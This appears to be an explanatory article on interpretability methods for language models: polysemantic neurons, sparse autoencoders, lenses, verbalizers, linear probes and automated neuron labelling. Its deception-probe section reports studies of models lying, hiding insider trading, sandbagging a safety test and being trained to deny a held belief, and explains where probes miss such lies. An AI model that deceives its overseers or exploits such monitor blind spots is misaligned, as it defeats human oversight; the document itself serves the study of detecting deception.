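# Free-form verbal explanation of neural network internals

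## What does it mean to describe a network's internals in words?

In free-form verbal explanation, a person or a language model describes in ordinary language what some part of an artificial neural network does, or what the network's internal state represents at a given moment, without choosing from a fixed list of answers. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier that detects one feature chosen in advance, such as whether a text is in French. Both methods belong to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network between input and output. Most of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

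Such models already produce words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still want to look inside because more of a capable model's problem-solving may happen without appearing in its text. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

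### Activations, neurons and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the transformer as a running sum. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). The vector goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position by itself. Both blocks compute a vector and add it to the one already there. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the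 probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer while it processes an input. In a language model, each layer computes one for every token, so a conversation of a thousand tokens in a model with fifty layers produces fifty thousand activations in the residual stream alone.

Neurons sit inside the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector by a stored list of weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function to produce a single number. When the number is large, researchers say the neuron fires. The neuron then scales its fixed output vector by this number and adds the result to the residual stream. If n₁ is the number that neuron 1 computes and w₁ is its output vector, the block adds n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … to the stream.

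A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and much of interpretability rests on the idea that directions in this space carry meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adopts a version of this idea in which each feature (roughly, an interpretable property of the input) has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The standard illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the model computes. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which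 makes training somewhat more likely to align features with individual neurons.

### Why one neuron may respond to several unrelated things

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The label "fires on Korean text" would be true of this second neuron but badly misleading, because it omits the other three kinds of text.

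The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present also produces a faint signal along the directions of other features. Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, cause less of this interference because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

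Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that perpendicular feature directions produce them if the directions are not aligned with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause. Suppose a model has a single neuron that either fires or does not, and the data have four mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

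In late 2026, researchers began to dispute openly how bad the problem is in modern models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers (Cammarata included) misread the canonical examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for weak firing and on what counts as a single thing. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that most neurons in another Qwen model have either one role or one causally dominant role, though they allow that some are genuinely polysemantic. On the other side of the dispute, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep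 their predictions nearly intact. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. So even if every neuron had a simple label, explaining one prediction of a large model would take very many labels.

### Reading an activation as a list

Polysemantic neurons led many researchers to look for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large dictionary. For an activation x it computes

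x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the strengths, so that most of them come out as zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations, and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions.

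After this training, somebody still has to look at the texts on which a direction is strongly present and write a label for it, a short description of what it responds to or does. A good score also doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. One argument for going back to neurons is that they need no second network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found them to be as sparse a basis as SAE features.

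The logit lens, a technique from 2020, describes a network's activations using the model's own vocabulary. The researcher takes an activation from a middle layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces a ranked list of tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this list as the prediction the model would make at that layer if later layers added nothing more. The method works to the extent that all layers represent information in roughly the same coordinates, and it can fail early in the network. In an example with GPT-Neo-2.7B from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The paper's tuned lens, which first passes the activation through a learned correction, did. Researchers have used both lenses to find facts that a model had been instructed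 not to reveal, so the token lists can contain information that the final output doesn't.

A probe's label, a token list and an SAE dictionary are closed vocabularies, because the possible answers are fixed before the activation is examined. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) makes this point about the logit lens and SAEs, which can express an activation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed set. In an open vocabulary, the answer can be any text.

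An SAE's vocabulary is closed in the sense that its dictionary is complete before anyone applies it to a new activation. But nobody chooses the directions in that dictionary, so an SAE may well find a concept that nobody expected, and the label for a direction can be any text.

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input, in place of a token's vector, and writes text about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* trains one by having a second model rebuild the activation from the text. *LatentQA* instead trains one to answer questions, and argues for open vocabularies on the grounds that a probe that outputs one number or one token limits the behaviours a researcher can capture.

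### Three distinctions

A description may concern a lasting component of the network or a single activation, and different evidence would refute it in each case. A component, such as a neuron or an SAE direction, persists from input to input. (Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use "component" only for built-in parts and call learned directions "abstractions", but people label both in much the same way.) The label "references to the 1980s" on a neuron is a claim about every text the model might read, and a few strong firings on medieval history would count against it, whereas a verbalizer's paragraph is a claim about one vector at one token. SAE readings involve both kinds of claim because they describe an activation by listing labelled components, so a mistake in one label carries over into every reading that uses it.

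Descriptions also differ in whether they cover what activates part of a network, what that part contains, or what it causes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the model's prediction both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in unrelated text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so some neurons whose inputs look incoherent may have outputs that look coherent.

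An activation may contain the user's occupation, in the sense that a good reader could recover it, even if the occupation has no effect on the reply. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about features on a scale from mere presence to an explanation of the network's computation, and they place a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention.

One such intervention is steering, which means adding a vector to an activation during a run and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, their verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned rabbits. They rewrote the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half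 the time. This is decent evidence that the activation held a plan and that the plan affected the output, but it doesn't support the other details in the verbalizer's text. Shone and Dunlap (2026) find in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering with the output vectors of single neurons works about as well as trained methods.

The description can be written by a person, another language model, or the target model itself, meaning the model whose internals are in question. A human analyst can read the texts that make a neuron fire and write a label, but a large model has far too many neurons for this. Feldhus and Kopf trace the automated version to a 2023 project in which one language model, GPT-4, labelled the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a finding that models can sometimes report the content of a vector that researchers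 have injected into them. Their own verbalizer falls between a separate model and the target, because it starts as a copy of the target and is then trained further. Who writes the description matters because any writer with knowledge of the world can fill gaps from that knowledge.

### One activation, four readings

An invented example, including the readings below, shows how the outputs differ. A user writes to a chatbot: "My father is 71 and on warfarin. His knee hurts, so he has started taking ibuprofen twice a day. Should he take it with food?" Warfarin thins the blood, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding, which the user has not asked about. Researchers take one activation from a middle layer at the question mark, before the model begins its reply.

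| Method | Invented output |
|---|---|
| Probe for "dangerous drug interaction" | 0.94 |
| Logit lens | "Yes", "bleeding", "It", "stomach", "war" |
| SAE features | medicines and doses (7.2); ageing parents (4.1); blood and bleeding (3.8); yes-or-no questions (1.9) |
| Verbalizer | "A worried daughter asks about her elderly father, who combines a blood thinner with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The question is about food, but the reply will probably turn to the risk of internal bleeding." |

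The probe gives a score for only one property, so it could not have named either drug or mentioned the father. Someone also had to think of drug interactions before training it. But researchers can run it on a thousand labelled conversations and learn how often it errs.

The logit lens can list any token in the vocabulary, so it can turn up a useful hint like "bleeding" without anyone asking about it, but it can't show how the tokens relate. The model may be about to warn of bleeding, or the word may appear only because it is associated with warfarin. If the vocabulary splits "warfarin" into pieces, the drug can appear only as a fragment such as "war", which a reader could easily misread.

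The SAE features include "ageing parents", which a researcher might not have thought to look for. But the features can only cover concepts that have a direction in the SAE's dictionary. Without a direction for drug interactions, the SAE lists medicines and bleeding as separate features, and the reader has to connect them. The labels may also be wrong. The feature labelled "ageing parents" might respond to any relative the user is worried about.

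Only the verbalizer connects the two drugs to the danger and the danger to the coming reply. But it could have mentioned anything, including things that are false. The message never indicates that the user is a daughter. The target model may have inferred this from the phrasing, or the verbalizer may have made it up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that their verbalizers do bring out traits such as a user's gender when the context allows the inference. They also find that verbalizers invent details, which they call confabulation, and that these details usually fit the theme of the text, which makes them hard to spot.

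Even the sentence about internal bleeding is open to doubt, because a verbalizer that recovered the names of the two drugs could have added the danger from its own medical knowledge, whether or not the target model had represented it. A probe can make a similar error by responding to any two drug names together, but its builders can check for that with harmless pairs of drugs. Nobody has such a test ready for the verbalizer's paragraph, because nobody knew what it would claim until it appeared.

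## What can a probe for a predefined feature show?

The probe in the warfarin example gave a single score for a feature that its builders had chosen and could test. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a fairly typical procedure to build probes for deception in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Building a linear probe

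The first step in building a probe is to find inputs that have the feature and inputs that lack it. Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true statements and cut the last five words from each, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. They then gave each shortened statement to the model twice as the beginning of its own reply, once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after an instruction to be a deceptive one. Only the instruction differs between the two versions.

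Next they ran the model on every version and recorded its activations at one layer. They kept only the activations at the tokens of the unfinished reply. If they had included those from the instruction, the probe could have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive".

The third step is to fit the probe. A linear probe has a weight vector w with one weight for each coordinate of the activation x. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·x. There are two common ways to choose w. The difference of means needs no training at all:

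w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the examples with the feature, and μ₋ is the average of those without it. A natural threshold is the score of the midpoint of the two averages.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and searches for the w and b that make the known labels as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the sum of −ln p over the examples with the feature and −ln(1 − p) over those without it. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. An activation has thousands of coordinates and the training set often has only a few hundred examples, so a great many different weight vectors would separate the two classes perfectly.

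For replies of several tokens, the builder must also choose whether to average the token scores or use only the last token. Finally, the builder tests the probe on examples it was not fitted to. Bajwa and Poesio held back a fifth of the statements for this.

### What the probe misses

Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, that examples with the feature averaged (2, 1), and that examples without it averaged (0, 1). The difference of means is w = (2, 0). The point halfway between the means is (1, 1), which scores 2, so the threshold is 2. A new activation of (1.9, 5) scores 2 × 1.9 + 0 × 5 = 3.8, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the feature as present.

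That may well be correct, but the second coordinate is 5, and both classes average 1 there. The activation is unusual, and the probe's output doesn't show this, because (1.9, 1) and (1.9, −40) would also score 3.8. Logistic regression would give the second coordinate some weight if it helped separate the training examples, but the probe would still return a single number for one predefined feature. In a real model the activation has thousands of coordinates, and any change perpendicular to a linear probe's weight vector doesn't affect its output.

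A probe can detect information along its own direction that written descriptions leave out. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a linear probe to detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, but the written explanations of the activations never mentioned this.

### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen example with the feature scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. If two examples with the feature score 3.8 and 1.5, and two without it score 2.2 and 0.4, then the example with the feature scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, examples without the feature tend to score higher than examples with it.

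AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, but using the probe as an alarm also requires choosing a threshold. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 on a set of lies by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They set its threshold so that it would flag 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies, even though the lies mostly scored higher than the honest answers in the same set.

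### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A high score on held-out data does not prove that the model represents the feature. If activations preserve the identity of the input words, a flexible classifier with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of those words, including one the model does not represent.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to account for a probe's own ability to memorise. Researchers were then using probes to find out whether language models represent grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang built a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical tags, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the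 probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on the language model ELMo. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's high score on random tags suggests that its 0.1-point gain on the real ones came from its greater capacity to learn. This is a good argument for linear probes, although even the linear one memorised a lot. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Accuracy on the real tags was slightly higher at ELMo's first layer than at its second, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher at the second, so the first layer may have led only because word identity is easier to read there.

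*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task only memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, and argues that this makes it unnecessary to tune the probe for selectivity.

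Researchers still use control tasks, and the more convincing ones preserve a specific shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves that shortcut but breaks any other link between activation and label. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

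### Does the model use what the probe finds?

To find out whether a model uses a feature that a probe can read, researchers can remove the feature and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. To remove a probe's direction w from an activation x, one computes

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

which turns the point (1.9, 5) from the example above into (0, 5). Every activation then scores zero on that probe. Other directions may still carry the feature, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction as well, and continued until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they let BERT's final step predict words from the altered activations.

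A linear probe on BERT's representations could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing the part of speech lowered it to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property lowered word prediction. BERT's final step seems to depend on parts of speech but not on phrase beginnings. Earlier layers may still have used phrase beginnings, since the information was removed after them. The removal also covered only information that a linear probe can detect.

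Steering tests the same question by adding a direction to the model's activations. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the small model Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented places, for example what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers about most of the invented places. If the signal the probe reads caused the model to decline to answer, strengthening it should produce more refusals. Adding the difference-of-means direction instead made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

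They found the opposite for output format. The model normally wraps JSON, a data format, in code marks. A single direction from the model's output weights showed whether the marks were coming, and adding it to the activation eliminated them in every test. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

The failed steering doesn't establish that the model makes no use of its distinction between real and invented places, because later layers may well use a different direction from the one the probe found. Fitting a probe yields only one of many directions that would separate the questions. Galeone and colleagues built two that were nearly perpendicular to each other, and both separated the questions almost perfectly.

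The fitting method also matters. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations best on new kinds of data, while the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, the pattern reversed. Most of the steering changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript but had little effect on the replies it wrote. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to steer four models towards simple topics such as coffee and chess. Probe weights did worse than directions from the logit lens, and the researchers think this was probably because the probes had learned spurious correlations. Successful steering is therefore decent evidence that a direction affects behaviour, especially if random directions don't have the same effect, but unsuccessful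 steering doesn't show that the direction has no effect.

### Deception probes

Researchers have tested probes for deception especially rigorously. A reader can check a probe for French against the text, but a competent lie looks like an honest answer. A working deception probe would therefore be valuable, but its errors would be hard to notice.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, introduced the design with unfinished true statements in 2025. They fitted a logistic regression to activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on much richer situations, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms on a safety test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests, which is impressive because the probe's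 training data contained no completed lies.

But the probe also fired on some completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play, and Al Zami and colleagues note that probes have fired on scenarios merely related to deception. A probe that responds to the topic of deception would do well on a test if the lies came from stories about fraud and the honest answers did not.

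Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. The code based it on the scores of single tokens, although the probe classifies a response by the average score over its tokens. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

The model's size may matter too. Bajwa and Poesio's best probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama were perfect on held-out statements and reached an AUROC of 0.992 on a set where honest and deceptive examples differ only in the system prompt, as they did in training. On the role-playing test, where the replies themselves differ, the best AUROC was 0.706. They quote 0.964 for the original probe on the 70-billion-parameter model.

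A single word, such as "deception", can cover several features. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes for the model Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. They trained a separate probe on each set, and nine of the ten probes scored at least 0.993 on new examples from their own set. The standard probe, which uses generic instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set in which the model is pressured to misstate facts it can otherwise state correctly.

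Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for less than 3%. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on the difficult set from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each set after seeing the results gave an average of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe. It seems that "deception" covers several features that lie in different directions, and that a probe finds whichever one its training examples share. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for that.

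**Liars' Bench** (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced in seven settings. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes of the standard design, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, have a balanced accuracy close to chance in most of these settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5. In the hardest setting, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although other tests have shown that it knows. The benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12 there, which means that it ranked the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in about 88% of pairs.

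Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40, and this is the probe that scored 0.936 but caught nothing. Its good ranking is less impressive than it looks, because 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge and few of the honest answers are. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activation, gives an AUROC of 0.916. To control for wording, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The probe still scored 0.779, while about 97% of random directions scored below 0.733. It therefore probably picked up something beyond the wording, but not much, and that could be a difference in the questions, which were not the same for the two groups.

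They also trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. The average AUROC was 0.983 on a probe's own training dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test dataset fell below chance. When they trained probes on all but one dataset, the average on the held-out dataset rose to 0.850.

**Models trained to lie.** Most of these tests use models that lie because a prompt tells or tempts them to. Cooney and colleagues wanted lies that come from training, and evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it tells the user. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One version treats every user as a woman. It chooses the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. In its written reasoning, which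 the probes did not read, the model states the belief and its plan to deny it.

Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each version, so the probes did not have to transfer between models. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction and 0.52 on the trained liars. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still tended to rank lies above honest answers, even though classifying them by its threshold was barely better than chance. They also built a probe that reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied. This probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

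The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe was still at chance, while the follow-up probe reached 0.85. The Apollo probe apparently cannot detect this kind of lie at all, whereas the follow-up probe fails because the model was trained to lie. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, both probes tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models, but nobody has shown that this holds for models trained to lie.

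All of these figures depend on labels, and labelling a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. In one part of Liars' Bench, an automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies. Some of the probes' apparent failures and successes may therefore be due to incorrect labels.

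## How are neurons and features given written descriptions, and how accurate are they?

Labelling starts with an existing neuron or SAE feature and describes what it responds to, whereas probing starts with a chosen feature and looks for a direction that detects it.

To describe a neuron or feature by hand, an analyst runs the network on a large collection of texts, records how strongly the component responds to each token, and reads the texts with the strongest responses. The analyst then writes a label that fits those texts. In an example from Feldhus and Kopf, three snippets about childhood memories, a deep appreciation for the power of science, and the rewards of a career are labeled "Personal experiences or opinions". But "warm feelings" and "sentences from application essays" would also fit. To choose between these labels, the analyst needs texts that some of them fit and others don't.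 For example, a bitter childhood memory should activate the neuron if the original label is right, but not if the neuron responds to warm feelings.

### From a list of concepts to a written phrase

In 2017, Bau and colleagues automated this procedure for image classifiers with Network Dissection. They collected images in which people had marked where about 1,200 concepts appear, including objects, materials and colours. For each neuron, the method finds the image areas that produce the top 0.5% of its activations and compares them with the marked areas for every concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area covered, counting the overlap once. If a neuron's areas total 300 pixels, those for "lamp" total 500, and the two overlap by 200, the score is 200/600, or about 0.33. The method labels the neuron with the highest-scoring concept.

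Because this vocabulary is closed, a neuron that responds to something nobody labeled can get only the nearest concept on the list, or no description at all.

MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, writes a phrase instead. They asked people to describe what the most activating image regions of various neurons had in common, and trained a model on the answers. For a new neuron, the model looks at the 15 images that activate it most. Many phrases will be true of those images, and vague ones are true of nearly any images, so MILAN looks for the phrase d with the highest value of

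ln p(d | E) − ln p(d)

where E stands for the neuron's image regions. This measures how much more probable the phrase becomes once the model has seen them. Suppose the regions raise the probability of "animals" from 0.1 to 0.2 and that of "golden retrievers" from 0.0005 to 0.05. "Animals" is still the more probable phrase, but it scores only ln 2, about 0.7, while "golden retrievers" scores ln 100, about 4.6.

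The turning point for language models was a 2023 OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated a neuron most, with the activation at each token, and asked for a short explanation. In a second step, called simulation, they gave GPT-4 the explanation and new excerpts without activations, and had it predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

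For example, a neuron might have activations of 0, 2, 10 and 0 on the four words "My golden retriever slept". A simulator working from the label "golden retrievers" might predict 0, 10, 10 and 0, which has a correlation of about 0.73 with the real activations. The correlation is below 1 because the simulator predicted a strong response at "golden", where the neuron barely responds.

Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. Both figures are very low, but nobody could tell why from the scores alone. GPT-4 may have written bad labels for neurons that could be labeled well, or the neurons may have no short description. GPT-4 may also have been bad at predicting activations from a decent label.

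High scores could also be misleading, because GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) recommends using a different model for each role, because a single model can misunderstand a concept in the same way in both, and the wrong explanation then still scores highly.

### How to score a label

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which is slow and takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a judge model reads the label and a text and decides whether the component fires anywhere in that text. In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those are the tokens the component fires on. Both methods use little enough compute to score very large numbers of features. The meaning of the scores depends a lot on which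 texts the judge sees.

Suppose a neuron fires on 20 of 1,000 texts, all about golden retrievers, and someone labels it "dogs". The label fits 100 of the texts, including those 20. Recall is the share of the firing texts that the label fits, which is 20/20 = 1.0. Precision is the share of the texts fitting the label on which the neuron fires, which is 20/100 = 0.2. The label is true in the sense that the neuron fires only on texts about dogs, but anyone who used it to predict when the neuron fires would be wrong about 80 of the 100 dog texts.

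The table compares "dogs" with the ideal label and with one that is too narrow. The last column gives the expected accuracy on a common form of detection test, in which the judge sees the 20 texts on which the neuron fires mixed with 20 random texts on which it does not.

| Label | Texts it fits | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on all 1,000 texts | Accuracy on 20 firing and 20 random silent texts |
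|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| golden retrievers | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| dogs | 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 92% | about 96% |
| golden retriever puppies | 5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 98.5% | 62.5% |

Accuracy on all 1,000 texts is nearly useless, because a label that fits none of them would score 98%. The balanced test is better at catching narrow labels, but it barely penalises broad ones such as "dogs". Only 80 of the 980 silent texts are about dogs, so a random sample of 20 contains one or two of them. If all 20 were about other breeds, the accuracy of "dogs" would fall to 50%.

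The AUROC can err in the other direction. Some researchers use it to measure how well a neuron's activation separates texts that fit a label from texts that don't. If the neuron fires equally strongly on all 20 golden retriever texts, "golden retriever puppies" gets an AUROC of about 0.99 and "dogs" gets 0.6. The same label for the same neuron can therefore score well in one study and poorly in another.

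In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) used this weakness to test the measures themselves. They removed many correct marks from the record of which inputs contain a concept, or added many false ones, and checked whether each measure's score fell. Many common measures failed at least one of these checks. For example, when the golden retriever neuron has the correct label, removing half of the 20 marks lowers recall to 0.5 but leaves precision at 1.0. Adding 20 false marks lowers precision to 0.5 but leaves recall at 1.0. A researcher who reports only precision or only recall would therefore miss one of the two kinds of error. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls to 0.67 in both cases.

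### Effects, experiments and directions

Most labels for SAE features still come from the method of Bills and colleagues, in which a language model summarises the texts that activate the feature most. This method has become cheap. In 2024, labelling all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total, including generating several candidate labels for each neuron and choosing the best with a scorer trained to approximate human judgement. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data.

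A summary of the inputs that activate a component may miss its function. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seems to have some unrelated functions. Many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the words before the activation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) therefore write labels from a feature's effect on the output. One of their methods multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with an activation. Another strengthens the feature during a run and records which tokens become more probable. A language model then turns the list of tokens into a description. This could have identified "boat", but it can't show which inputs activate the feature, and the token list may be unreadable for a feature that mostly acts on later layers.

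Agents can now run the analyst's whole procedure. In SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in 2026, a language model proposes an explanation of an SAE feature, tests it against the feature's activations and revises it. Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions, which they then tested in several ways. A judge that read a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, so a description as broad as "dogs" would do about as well.

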